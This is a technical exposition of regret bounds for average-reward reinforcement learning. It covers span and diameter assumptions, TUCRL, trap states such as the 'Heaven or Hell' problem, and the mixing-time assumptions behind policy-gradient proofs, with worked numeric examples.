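Var sums the variance in the optimal value of the next state over all steps the agent takes. In a long run it is at most of order *HT*, which gives a regret bound of √(*HSAT*). But in a deterministic MDP Var is zero, so with a known span the regret grows only logarithmically with *T*. In the example, only climbing has a random outcome, so Var stops growing once the agent stops falling into the Pit.

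If the span is known, setting *c* = 2*H* gives a burn-in of order *HS*³*A*. If it is unknown, Zamir and colleagues set *c* = √(*T*/(*S*³*A*)), so the cap rises with the length of the run and is high enough once *T* reaches order *H*²*S*³*A*. With this choice, the second term in the bound is at most √(*SAT*).

The table gives the burn-in formulas from Zamir and colleagues and evaluates them for the example with *p* = 0.01, where *H* = 80.8 and *S* = *A* = 3. REGAL.C and SCAL never reach the optimal rate in general.

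| Algorithm | Leading rate | Needs a bound on *H* | Efficient planning | Burn-in | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGAL.C | *cS*√(*AT*) | yes | no | – | – |
| SCAL | *c*√(Γ*SAT*) | yes | yes | – | – |
| EBF | √(*HSAT*) | yes | no | *H*⁶*S*⁴*A*⁴ + *H*⁶*S*⁶*A*² + *H*³*S*¹²*A*³ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| PMEVI-DT | √(*HSAT*) | no | yes | *H*¹⁰*S*⁴⁰*A*²⁰ | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| FOCUS, span known | √(*HSAT*) | yes | yes | *HS*³*A* | 6,500 |
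| FOCUS, span unknown | √(*HSAT*) | no | yes | *H*²*S*³*A* | 530,000 |

The step counts leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparison but do not predict when an algorithm will perform well. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) warns against directly comparing guarantees that take the span as input with guarantees that do not. It also replaces *H* with 1 whenever *H* is less than 1. An MDP with a single state has a span of zero, but an agent must still learn which action gives the most reward, and this alone can cause regret of order √(*AT*).

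### The cost of not knowing the span

For FOCUS, not knowing the span raises the burn-in from *H* to *H*². To prove that this dependence on *H* is unavoidable, Zamir and colleagues use two MDPs that differ in only one transition:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state in the first MDP | Next state in the second MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | leave | 0 | 2 with probability 1/*B*, otherwise 1 | the same |
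| 2 | stay | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | leave | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first MDP, the agent should reach state 2 and stay there for a gain of 1. The span is *B*, because reaching state 2 takes *B* unrewarded steps on average. In the second MDP, the reward in state 2 lasts only one step, so the agent should stay in state 1 for a gain of 0.5, and the span is 0.5. An agent cannot tell the two MDPs apart until it reaches state 2.

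Let *T* = 1,000,000 and *B* = 10,000, and suppose an algorithm guaranteed an expected regret of at most √(*HSAT*) + *HSA* in both MDPs. In the first, this bound is 240,000. An agent that never reaches state 2 has a regret of at least 500,000, so the agent must reach it with probability greater than one half. On average, that takes more than 5,000 attempts to leave. The agent has to make the same attempts in the second MDP, where each adds about 0.5 to its regret. Its regret there is therefore at least about 2,500, which exceeds the guaranteed bound of 1,416.

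The general theorem replaces *HSA* with *H*^α*SA* and allows constant and logarithmic factors. For any α below 2, no algorithm can satisfy such a bound in every MDP when *T* is large enough. An agent told that the span was at most 0.5 could rule out the first MDP and never try to leave state 1. But if that information were wrong, the agent would lose 0.5 per step forever.

This gap arises because the agent has to travel to state 2 to learn about it. Zamir and colleagues note that the gap disappears if the learner has a simulator that can show the outcome of any action in any state. Knowing the span does not entirely remove the burn-in. They proved that, for any algorithm, some MDP with diameter at most *D* causes a regret of at least *T*/4 in every run of *T* ≤ *DSA*/32 steps.

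### Traps remain excluded

The span-based bounds hold in weakly communicating MDPs, some of which have infinite diameter. In a weakly communicating MDP, the agent can permanently lose access only to states that it would eventually leave for good under any policy, and it can always achieve the optimal gain. Suppose we swap the rewards in Bartlett and Tewari's two-state example, so that state 1 gives a reward of 1 and state 2 gives 1 − α, and let the agent stay in state 1. An agent that leaves state 1 loses α per step forever. The optimal gain then differs between the two states, so the MDP is not weakly communicating and none of the bounds apply.

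A small span is not evidence that an environment is free of traps. Fruit and colleagues describe an environment with two states, with rewards of 0 and 1. The agent has no choice of action and moves to the other state with probability θ at each step. The span is 1/(2θ), which grows without limit as θ approaches zero. But at θ = 0 the span is zero, even though the agent can never leave the state it starts in and so receives a reward of 0 forever or 1 forever.

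The same happens in the Pit, where sealing the exit lowers the span to 0.8 because biases do not reflect differences in gain. For a run of a million steps, setting *H* = 0.8 in √(*HSAT*) gives about 2,700, but an agent that falls into the sealed Pit early loses about 800,000 in reward.

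## What happens to regret guarantees when the diameter is infinite?

An infinite diameter can mean that the agent can never reach some states, or that it can enter states it can never leave. In both cases, UCRL2's regret can grow linearly with *T*. A better algorithm can avoid this in the first case but not in the second.

### States the agent cannot reach

In the taxi problem, a standard test in which a taxi must take a passenger to a destination, a state is any combination of the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. Of the 500 states, 100 can't be reached from any starting state. Fruit and colleagues ran a UCRL2-type algorithm on this problem, and its regret grew linearly.

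Optimistic algorithms can lose their regret guarantees when the diameter is infinite because they always assign an optimistic gain of 1 to a plan that keeps trying to reach an unvisited state, however unlikely it is to succeed.

A minimal example shows how much this can cost. Suppose there is one real state with two actions, "work" and "rest", which give rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 and leave the agent where it is. The designer has also listed a second state, which neither action reaches. After *N* tries of an action, UCRL2's confidence limits still allow a probability of about *k*/√*N* of reaching the second state, where *k* is the same for both actions. The agent therefore expects to arrive after √*N*/*k* further tries. Compared with the reward of 1 that it hopes for, it loses 0.2 per step on the way if it works and 0.5 if it rests. It chooses the action with the smaller expected loss, so it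 rests whenever

$$0.5\,\sqrt{N_{\text{rest}}} < 0.2\,\sqrt{N_{\text{work}}}, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad N_{\text{rest}} < 0.16\, N_{\text{work}} .$$

Each episode continues until one of the counts doubles, so the ratio of rest to work varies between about 0.16 and 0.32. The agent therefore spends at least 14% of its steps resting, and its regret grows by at least 0.04 per step forever.

Unreachable states undermine regret guarantees only if the agent thinks they might give reward. In *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020) studied tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal repeatedly, in as few steps as possible. They proved that UCRL2's regret in these tasks grows only at order √*T* as long as the agent can reach the goal from every state, even if some states are inaccessible from others. The agent knows in advance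 that only the goal gives reward, so the goal is the best state in every plausible model. The proof therefore requires a bound only on the time it takes to reach the goal.

In posterior sampling, an alternative to optimism, the agent draws one MDP at random, weighted by how probable it considers each, and follows the best policy for it. The guarantees for posterior sampling with infinite diameters also had problems. In *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) found an error in one proof, which assumed that overestimates and underestimates of the gain cancel out. In their counterexample, the reward is always 0 or always 1, with equal probability, and the agent draws a new model as soon as it receives a reward or after 1,000 steps. It therefore corrects a wrong belief that the reward is 0 after one step, but keeps a wrong belief that the reward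 is 1 for 1,000 steps. Other bounds grow with the largest bias span that the agent considers possible, and Fruit and colleagues argue that this span is infinite for most continuous prior distributions.

### TUCRL

SCAL avoids the endless search by capping the values of states, but it needs an upper bound on the bias span in advance. Fruit and colleagues designed truncated upper-confidence reinforcement learning (TUCRL) to work without that bound.

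The simplest remedy, planning only with states the agent has already visited, could again make regret grow linearly, because the agent might never try an action that leads to a new and better state. In TUCRL, the agent instead considers unvisited states only as outcomes of actions it has rarely tried. Once it has tried an action in some state more than about √(*t*/(*SA*)) times by step *t*, its model assigns zero probability to that action leading from that state to an unvisited one. Transitions between visited states remain possible within the usual confidence limits.

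The threshold rises with time, so the agent eventually reconsiders what it has excluded. Suppose we add one unreachable state to Home, Field and Pit, so that *S* = 4 and *A* = 3. The threshold is about 289 tries at step 1,000,000 and 577 at step 4,000,000. If the agent has tried an action 400 times by step 1,000,000, its model excludes unvisited states as outcomes of that action. If the count is still 400 at step 4,000,000, it is below the threshold, and the model allows those outcomes again.

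With probability at least 1 − δ, TUCRL's regret is at most of order

$$D_{\text{r}}\sqrt{\Gamma_{\text{r}}\, S_{\text{r}}\, A\, T} \;+\; D_{\text{r}}^{2}\, S^{3} A ,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where the subscript r restricts a quantity to the states that the agent can reach. The infinite diameter of the full MDP does not appear.

The proof is difficult mainly because the agent may exclude a transition that exists, so the true MDP may not be among the plausible ones. Suppose the agent has not yet found some reachable state. It could travel there in at most $D_{\text{r}}$ steps on average, so at least one action in a visited state must lead to unvisited states with a probability of at least 1/$D_{\text{r}}$. If *t* is large enough and the agent had tried this action more often than the threshold, it would almost certainly have reached an unvisited state, so it must have tried the action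 less often. The model therefore still allows the action to lead to an unvisited state with the maximum reward, which makes the optimistic gain as high as possible. If the agent has already found every reachable state, the excluded transitions do not exist. In both cases, its estimate of the gain is at least *g\**, apart from a small planning error.

Fruit and colleagues also proved that the agent spends at most 2(√($S_{\text{r}}$*AT*) + $S_{\text{r}}$*A*) steps on actions below the threshold, or about 6,000 in a million-step run of the example. The condition that *t* be large enough is much more restrictive. With *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the proof does not rule out maximum regret for about the first 30 billion steps, even if the agent has already visited every state except the unreachable one.

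The experiments needed far less time, partly because Fruit and colleagues narrowed the confidence intervals to 1% of their theoretical width for the taxi problem. TUCRL learned with the 100 unreachable states included. Without those states, TUCRL had slightly higher regret than the UCRL2-type algorithm, and SCAL did better than TUCRL by using its bound on the span.

They also tested the three-state problem from the SCAL experiments, with the diameter set to infinity. SCAL's regret seemed to grow logarithmically. TUCRL's grew like √*T*, in jumps that became less frequent. Each jump occurred when the threshold exceeded an action's count and the agent spent a whole episode searching for the unreachable state again.

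### Efficient early or logarithmic later

Without prior knowledge, an agent cannot avoid such repeated searches unless it accepts a very long delay in other environments. Fruit and colleagues proved this with a family of MDPs that differ only in a number ε, which is the only thing the agent doesn't know. The agent starts in state *x*. One action keeps it there and gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives no reward and moves it to state *y* with probability ε. Once it reaches *y*, it can collect a reward of 1 per step. If ε is positive, the optimal gain is 1 and the diameter is 1/ε. If ε is zero, *y* is unreachable, the optimal gain is 0.5 and the diameter is infinite.

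We might ask for an algorithm with two properties:

1. For every positive ε, its expected regret is below *T*/6 after a number of steps that is polynomial in 1/ε.
2. For ε = 0, its expected regret eventually grows no faster than some power of log *T*.

No algorithm has both properties. Until the agent reaches *y*, its observations don't depend on ε. Let *n* be the number of times it tries the second action in *T* steps if it never reaches *y*. Then *n* must keep growing with *T*, because otherwise a small enough ε would leave the agent stuck in *x* too often for the first property to hold.

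If ε = 0, each try adds 0.5 to the regret, so the regret is *n*/2. The second property therefore limits *n* to at most a power of log *T*. Now suppose that ε = 1/*n*. All *n* tries fail with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is more than 1/3 for *n* ≥ 10. If they all fail, the agent loses at least *T*/2, so its expected regret is above *T*/6. Since *n* = 1/ε is at most a power of log *T*, *T* eventually exceeds any polynomial in 1/ε, and regret this large then violates the first property.

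Suppose ε = 0.001, so the agent needs about 1,000 tries to reach *y*. If it makes √*T* tries, it gets there after about a million steps. If it makes only 20 log *T* tries, it needs about 5 × 10²¹ steps. If *y* is unreachable, the agent loses 500 units of reward over a million steps with the first strategy and 138 with the second. Fruit and colleagues argue that an algorithm should always prioritize the first property, as TUCRL does. SCAL can have the second property, but it has the first only for values of ε consistent with its bound on the span.

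Boone's logarithmic regret in every communicating MDP is consistent with this result, because the MDP with ε = 0 is not communicating. An agent that knows it is in a communicating MDP knows that *y* is reachable. The result applies to FOCUS when the span is unknown. FOCUS's regret bound still contains a term of order √(*SAT*) in a deterministic MDP such as the one with ε = 0.

### States the agent cannot leave

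In that family, an agent that fails to reach *y* can try again, but an agent that falls into a trap cannot. The earlier example of two one-way doors is a version of the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits to Marcus Hutter. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, write it as two MDPs. In one, action 1 leads from the start to Heaven, where the reward is 1 per step forever, and action 2 leads to Hell, where it is 0. In the other, the two actions are swapped. As with the doors, an algorithm's expected regrets in the two MDPs add up to about *T*, so at least one is about *T*/2 or more.

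The algorithm can only divide this loss between the two MDPs, through its probability of choosing action 1 on the first step. It must set that probability before observing anything, and no later action makes any difference. Better confidence limits, more computing power or a longer run therefore cannot help. Osband and Van Roy point out that *T*/2 remains the limit even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which action is right. The agent can learn that only by making the irreversible choice.

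Wang and Si attribute the failure to the agent visiting the start only once. If Hell led back to the start with probability 0.01 per step, an agent that chose wrongly would lose about 100 units of reward before returning, and would then know the right action. Tossing a coin for the first choice would give an expected regret of about 50, however long the run.

A safe alternative reduces the unavoidable regret but still leaves it proportional to *T*. Suppose an agent starts at Field, where it can always work for a reward of 0.8 per step. In one MDP, digging leads to the sealed Pit. In another, it uncovers a treasure that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The two look identical until the agent digs, so it waits equally long on average in both. Let *x* be the expected fraction of the run that passes before it digs. Its expected regret is then at least 0.8(1 − *x*)*T* in the MDP with the Pit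 and at least 0.2*xT* in the one with the treasure. The larger of these bounds is smallest at *x* = 0.8, where both equal 0.16*T*. Every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least 160,000 over a million steps in at least one of the two MDPs. Plaut and colleagues describe the same dilemma, in which the agent can neither neglect nor risk an unexplored action because it could lead to paradise or disaster.

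### What "any finite MDP" leaves out

Fruit and colleagues introduce TUCRL as the first algorithm that can explore efficiently in "any finite Markov Decision Process" without prior knowledge. However, their theorem, in its general form, assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which excludes Heaven or Hell. The reachable states therefore form a communicating set. The MDP may contain traps elsewhere, but the agent cannot enter them.

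The sealed Pit violates this assumption if the agent starts at Home, because the agent can reach the Pit but cannot return. If the agent starts in the Pit, the assumption holds, but only because no other state is reachable. The benchmark is then the Pit's gain of 0.

The assumption also rules out some harmless starting states, such as one that the agent can leave by only one route and never return to. Fruit and colleagues list these states as an open question. They defend the assumption as fairly common in practice because every problem with restarts satisfies it, but in those problems the restart is what returns the agent to its starting state.

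When the assumption fails, an agent using TUCRL can do badly even compared with the best it could do inside the trap. Suppose the sealed Pit has a second action, "rest", with a reward of 0.1. TUCRL excludes only transitions to *unvisited* states, and an agent that has fallen in has already visited Home and Field, so climbing out remains plausible forever. As in the example of work and rest, the agent therefore spends roughly half its steps climbing, and on each of them it forgoes the 0.1 reward for resting.

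Home and Field are unreachable from the Pit, so a better algorithm could fix this part of the problem. If the agent had not observed a transition after enough tries, the algorithm could exclude it, even if it led to a visited state, and reconsider it occasionally. The agent would then earn close to 0.1 per step. No change to the algorithm can recover the other 0.7, because the agent needed to know where digging led before it first dug.

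Guarantees that allow for reachable traps therefore rely on more than a better way for the agent to learn from its own data. The main algorithm of Tarbouriech and colleagues requires that the agent can reach the goal from every state. To allow dead ends, they assume that the agent knows an upper bound *J* on the expected cost of reaching the goal from the start under the best policy. They also give the agent an action that returns it to the start from any state, at a cost of *J*. The regret bound then has the same form as before, with *J* in place of the infinite diameter. Because the agent can always return, it can learn about dead ends by visiting them. Plaut and colleagues leave the traps inescapable and let the agent ask a mentor before it acts.

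## What do average-reward policy-gradient proofs assume about mixing?

UCRL2 and its successors estimate the environment's transition probabilities and plan with them. Policy-gradient methods work without such a model, by estimating how small changes in the policy's action probabilities would affect reward and then shifting those probabilities in the direction that increases it. In an actor-critic method, a "critic" estimates how good each action is under the current policy, and an "actor" uses these estimates to update the policy. PPO and other widely used algorithms are of this type.

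Most regret proofs for average-reward policy-gradient methods assume ergodicity in the strict sense, where every policy keeps visiting every state. The resulting bounds depend on the mixing time and the hitting time.

### Mixing time and hitting time

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy π from state *s*, and let $P_\pi^t(s,\cdot)$ be the probabilities of the states it may occupy after *t* steps. In an ergodic, aperiodic MDP, these probabilities approach a stationary distribution μ_π, which gives the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, define

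$$t_{\text{mix}} = \max_{\pi}\, \min\left\{ t \ge 1 : \left\| P_\pi^t(s,\cdot) - \mu_\pi \right\|_1 \le \tfrac14 \ \text{ for every } s \right\}, \qquad t_{\text{hit}} = \max_{\pi}\, \max_{s}\, \frac{1}{\mu_\pi(s)} .$$

After $t_{\text{mix}}$ steps, the state distribution under any policy barely depends on the starting state. The hitting time is the average number of steps between visits to the same state, maximized over all states and policies. Other papers use "hitting time" for the time an agent takes to travel from one state to another.

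A related condition, uniform ergodicity, requires the starting state's influence to fade exponentially. Ortner (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration*, states it as

$$\sup_{s}\, d_{TV}\!\left(P_\pi^n(s,\cdot),\, \mu_\pi\right) \le L\,\theta^{n} \quad \text{for some finite } L \text{ and some } \theta < 1,$$

where the total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is half the sum of absolute differences that Wei and colleagues use.

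For example, a machine might break down with probability 0.01 per step while running and restart with probability 0.04 per step while broken. The operator's two settings change the reward but not these probabilities. In the long run, the machine runs 80% of the time. If it starts broken, the total variation distance after *n* steps is 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ, so *L* = 0.8 and θ = 0.95. The mixing time is 37 steps by Wei and colleagues' definition and 23 by Ortner's, which allows a larger difference. The hitting time is 5, because the machine is broken on one step in five.

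### Evaluating a policy from one trajectory

To improve a policy, the learner needs to know which actions are better than the policy's average. The relevant quantity is the total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following π, minus the gain at every step:

$$q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left(r_t - g^{\pi}\right) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \right].$$

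If a new policy π′ replaces π, the gain changes by exactly

$$g^{\pi'} - g^{\pi} = \sum_{s} \mu_{\pi'}(s) \sum_{a} \left[\pi'(a\mid s) - \pi(a\mid s)\right] q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

so moving probability towards actions with higher *q* raises the gain.

The sum in *q* is infinite, but the learner has to stop after some number of steps *N*, so it leaves out every later difference between the expected reward and the gain. The proofs need mixing because these differences persist for as long as the state distribution depends on the start. Suppose the machine earns 1 per step while running and nothing while broken. If it starts broken, it earns 16 units less in total than it would at the gain of 0.8 per step. A learner that stops after 37 steps leaves out 2.4 of these units, and one that stops after 100 steps leaves out about 0.1.

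Discounting avoids this problem, as Arda and Eryilmaz (2026) explain in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*. A discounted learner can stop at a random time chosen so that its estimate is correct on average. Discounting also gives weight to the starting states, so a designer can ensure that every state has weight by letting the agent start in any of them. This doesn't work for average reward, because a stationary distribution doesn't depend on the starting state. Letting the discount factor γ approach 1 doesn't help either, because existing policy-gradient bounds grow with up to the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ).

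### Where the mixing time enters the bound

Wei and colleagues' algorithm for ergodic MDPs, MDP-OOMD, runs a separate bandit algorithm in each state. A bandit algorithm learns which of several options gives the most reward from the rewards of those it tries. The agent follows one policy throughout an episode, then each bandit algorithm updates the action probabilities for its state.

To evaluate the actions in state *s*, the learner waits for a visit to *s*, adds up the rewards over a window of *N* + 1 steps, and divides the total by the probability of the action it took in *s*. It then waits about *N* steps before looking for another visit, so that successive windows are nearly independent. The average over windows estimates *q* plus a constant that is the same for every action, so the constant does not affect the comparison.

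Wei and colleagues set *N* = 4$t_{\text{mix}}$ log₂ *T*. Since the distance to the stationary distribution is at most $2 \cdot 2^{-t/t_{\text{mix}}}$ for *t* ≥ 2$t_{\text{mix}}$, the part of the sum beyond the window is at most 1/*T*³. In a million-step run of the machine, *N* is about 2,950, so the learner gets at most about 170 windows for each state.

Expected regret is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{A\,T\,\rho\; t_{\text{mix}}^{3}} \;+\; T^{1/4}\,(A\, t_{\text{hit}})^{3/4}\; t_{\text{mix}}^{9/4} \;+\; A\, t_{\text{hit}}\; t_{\text{mix}}^{2}, \qquad \rho = \max_{\pi} \sum_{s} \frac{\mu_{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu_\pi(s)},$$

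up to logarithmic factors. The coefficient ρ is large if some policy rarely visits states that the optimal policy π\* often visits. It lies between *S* and $t_{\text{hit}}$.

The first term contains the cube of the mixing time. The reward in a window can be as large as the window is long, so the squared error of one estimate grows with $t_{\text{mix}}^2$. Longer windows also mean fewer of them, which adds the third factor of $t_{\text{mix}}$. The hitting time determines the episode length because each episode must be long enough for the agent to visit every state. For the machine, the three terms add up to more than a million at *T* = 1,000,000, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at that point, even without its constants.

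MDP-OOMD requires the values of $t_{\text{mix}}$ and $t_{\text{hit}}$ in advance. A second algorithm in the same paper, based on Q-learning, requires only a weakly communicating MDP and an upper bound on the bias span. However, its regret grows at order $T^{2/3}$.

### Why a finite diameter is not enough

The diameter uses the *best* policy for getting from each state to each other state, whereas $t_{\text{mix}}$ and $t_{\text{hit}}$ use the *worst* policy overall. The machine and the Home, Field and Pit example have almost the same diameter, but only the machine satisfies the ergodic assumption.

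| | Machine | Home, Field and Pit, *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 100 | 101 |
| Mixing time (Wei and colleagues' definition) | 37 | infinite |
| Hitting time | 5 | infinite |

In the second environment, the optimal policy never returns to Home from Field, so μ(Home) = 0 and the hitting time is infinite. The effect of the starting state still fades within 208 steps under this policy. It never fades under the policy that waits at Home and works at Field, so the mixing time is infinite.

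*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (2022) calls ergodic MDPs "self-explorative" because the environment takes the agent to every state, so the learner needs no bonus for visiting rare ones. However, the model the learner estimates from its observations may not be ergodic. For example, if a machine has broken down and not yet restarted, the observed frequencies give a model in which it stays broken forever.

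### Choosing among whole policies

Ortner's OSP algorithm shows how small the regret can be under uniform ergodicity. It treats each deterministic policy as one option in a bandit problem. For each policy, it builds an artificial trajectory from past observations, using each observation at most once. It then adds a bonus to the trajectory's average reward and follows the policy with the highest total.

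The size of the bonus comes from a concentration inequality for Markov chains. If *r̄*ₙ is the average reward over *n* steps, then

$$\Pr\left[\,\left|\bar r_n - \mathbb{E}[\bar r_n]\right| \ge \varepsilon\,\right] \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^{2} n}{9\,t_{\text{mix}}}\right).$$

Roughly speaking, *n* steps are worth *n*/$t_{\text{mix}}$ independent observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

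$$10\,\log\!\left(\frac{16\,T^{2}}{\delta}\right)\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}\,S A T} .$$

OSP avoids UCRL2's extra factor of √*S* by estimating the average reward of whole policies instead of each transition separately.

The guarantee applies only to very long runs. For the machine with δ = 0.05, the condition on *T* requires about 670 trillion steps. OSP also has to evaluate all *A*^*S* deterministic policies, and it needs an upper bound on the mixing time. Ortner suggests guessing log *T*, but log *T* reaches the machine's mixing time of 23 only after nearly 10 billion steps.

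### Learning without knowing the mixing time

*Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that average-reward algorithms with guarantees commonly required an upper bound on the mixing time. Multi-level Monte Carlo removes this requirement. The learner draws a random window length, usually short but occasionally very long, and gives extra weight to the difference that a longer window makes. On average, its estimate is as accurate as one that always uses the longest window, but it needs far fewer samples.

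*Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) reviews several actor-critic methods of this kind, including MLMC-NAC, and notes that their analyses still assume ergodicity. The learner no longer needs to know the mixing time, though that time must still be finite.

Ergodicity is also the standard assumption for policies with general parameters, such as neural networks. *Regret Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2023) and *Order-Optimal Regret with Novel Policy Gradient Approaches in Infinite-Horizon Average Reward MDPs* (2024) both define mixing and hitting times as the largest values over all parameter settings. Ganesh and Aggarwal list the two papers' regret as *T*^(3/4) and √*T* respectively.

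Arda and Eryilmaz show that some dependence on the mixing time is unavoidable for a critic. With a simulator that can sample any action in any state, estimating a policy's action values to within ε takes at least of order

$$\frac{S\,t_{\text{mix}}^{2}\,(A + t_{\text{mix}})}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

samples in the worst case, and their critic matches this up to logarithmic factors.

This is the number of samples needed to evaluate policies accurately, and finding a good policy can take fewer. According to Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, about *SAH*/ε² samples from the same kind of simulator are enough, where *H* is the larger of the bias span and 1. Wei and colleagues' bounds imply that the span is at most ten times the mixing time, and it can be far smaller.

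### From ergodic to unichain

Ganesh and Aggarwal replace ergodicity with the unichain condition, so their algorithm, NAC-B, allows transient states and periodicity. If a chain alternates between two states, its state distribution never settles, but the share of time it has spent in each state approaches one half. In general, after *t* steps, the time-averaged distribution differs from the stationary one by at most *C*/*t*. *C* is the expected time to enter the recurrent class plus the expected time ($C_{\text{tar}}$) to reach a state drawn at random from the stationary distribution.

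This error shrinks much more slowly than an exponential one, so NAC-B averages over batches of about √*T* steps. Its expected regret is at most of order

$$T\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}}\right) + \sqrt{T}\left(C^{2} C_{\text{tar}} + C_{\text{tar}}\right),$$

again up to logarithmic factors. The two ε terms measure how well the chosen policies and the critic can represent what they need to. Unless both are zero, the bound grows linearly with *T*. The proof also requires every parameter to have a minimum influence on the agent's actions.

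The unichain condition still excludes traps that an agent could avoid. Once in a trap, the agent ends up in a recurrent class inside it. A policy that stays outside the trap has another recurrent class outside it, so the MDP is not unichain. The Home, Field and Pit example violates the condition even with an exit, because the policy that waits at Home and works at Field has more than one recurrent class.

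We could exclude this policy by requiring the agent to give every action a probability of at least 1%. With *p* = 0.01, an agent that otherwise behaves optimally would then spend about half its time in the Pit and earn only 0.39 per step. With *p* = 0.001, it would earn about 0.07.

Yang and colleagues also assume the unichain condition, for a problem in which the transition probabilities may differ from those in the simulator by a total variation distance of up to σ. They judge a policy by its average reward under the worst such probabilities. Let *H*₀ be the bias span of the original MDP and *H*σ the span of the robust problem, each replaced by 1 if it is smaller. The necessary and sufficient number of samples is of order

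$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^{2}} \min\{H_0, H_\sigma\} \ \text{ if } \varepsilon \gtrsim \sigma H_0, \qquad \frac{SA}{\varepsilon^{2}}\left(\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\} + \sigma H_\sigma^{2}\right) \ \text{ if } \varepsilon \lesssim \sigma H_0 ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. An earlier robust guarantee used mixing times and assumed uniform ergodicity under all permitted transition probabilities. The new result removes the mixing time, but the MDP must be unichain for all of them. For Home, Field and Pit with *p* = 0.01, allowing σ = 0.01 would already include the sealed Pit.

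### A gradient that is zero before the cliff

*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* drops the unichain condition. The learner uses a simulator and keeps the probability of every action above a minimum α. It finds a policy within ε of the best such policy, using a number of samples that scales as 1/ε⁶ and also depends on α. As α approaches zero, the gain of that best policy approaches the best gain among policies that give every action some probability.

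In the sealed Pit example, this benchmark is 0 because every positive policy eventually digs and earns nothing after that. All policies therefore count as near-optimal, although an agent that never digs earns 0.8 from Home or Field.

The gradient also does not point toward less digging. In transient states, the paper's formula compares actions by the long-run average reward that follows them. Under any positive policy, this average is 0 after working, returning or digging. The gradient is therefore zero however rarely the agent digs, and the gain jumps to 0.8 only when the probability of digging is exactly zero. The paper acknowledges that the gain can be discontinuous at the edge of the policy space, so it restricts the search to the interior.

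### When mixing times grow with the environment

A finite mixing time may still be too large for these guarantees to be useful. In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) studied families of environments that grow while keeping regions with an interior, where the agent spends some of its time away from the exits. They proved that the optimal policy's mixing time in these environments grows at least as fast as some positive power of the number of states. The longer an agent stays in one region, the longer its state depends on where it began.

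They tested this by joining seven Atari games into one environment and playing them with pretrained policies. They measured how many steps it took to estimate the average reward to a given accuracy, which is how E3 defines mixing. The number of steps grew roughly linearly with the number of games and with the time spent in each game before a switch. They extrapolated to a common benchmark with six games of 50 million steps each and estimated that 10% accuracy would take about 5 billion steps.

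A learner that updates its policy much sooner adapts to the current game and does worse on the others. In a small grid world with up to 1,000 different goals, agents trained for 10,000 steps did little better than chance when there were many goals and each lasted a long time. Riemer and colleagues suggest estimating the stationary distribution directly. In small tabular problems, versions of Q-learning that did this had lower regret than standard methods as the environments grew.

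However, a long mixing time does not always make an environment hard to learn. If we make the machine's transitions a thousand times rarer, its mixing time rises to about 37,000 steps. But if a broken machine earned 0.99 per step instead of 0, the bias span would be only 200, and a span-based regret bound would depend on that smaller number. This argument fails when the slow transitions separate regions with very different rewards, because the span then grows too.

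A large diameter does not imply slow mixing either. Riemer and colleagues use the inequality 2$t_{\text{mix}}$ ≥ *D*, with *D* defined by expected travel times under the policy. The machine is a counterexample, since 2$t_{\text{mix}}$ = 2 × 23 = 46, which is less than *D* = 100. The inequality holds if *D* instead counts the transitions on the shortest possible route. Their main theorem uses a separate argument about bottlenecks.

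Their analysis also assumes that every policy is unichain and aperiodic. They say any problem can meet this assumption if we add a tiny constant ε to every transition probability and rescale, which changes each policy's average reward only by an amount of order ε. That bound fails in environments with traps. In a three-state MDP, the modification is equivalent to restarting the agent in a random state with a probability of about 3ε per step. With the sealed Pit, a third of these restarts put the agent in the Pit, where it stays until the next restart. An agent that always works at Field therefore earns about 0.53 per step instead of 0.8, however small ε is. The restarts also let the agent leave the Pit, which is impossible in the original environment.

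## Does optimism lead an agent towards fatal states?

An optimistic agent favours actions it has little data about. If an action is certain to be fatal, an agent that is still running has never taken it, so the action keeps the highest possible estimate.

Suppose that the Pit is sealed (*p* = 0), no reward exceeds 1 and γ = 0.99. An R-max agent stands at Field with enough data on every action except "dig". Working forever is worth 80, as before, but the agent assumes that an untried action leads to the maximum reward at every step, so its estimate for digging is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent therefore digs, although the true value of digging is 0. Its estimate would also be 100 if digging uncovered a treasure, so the choice does not show a preference for danger.

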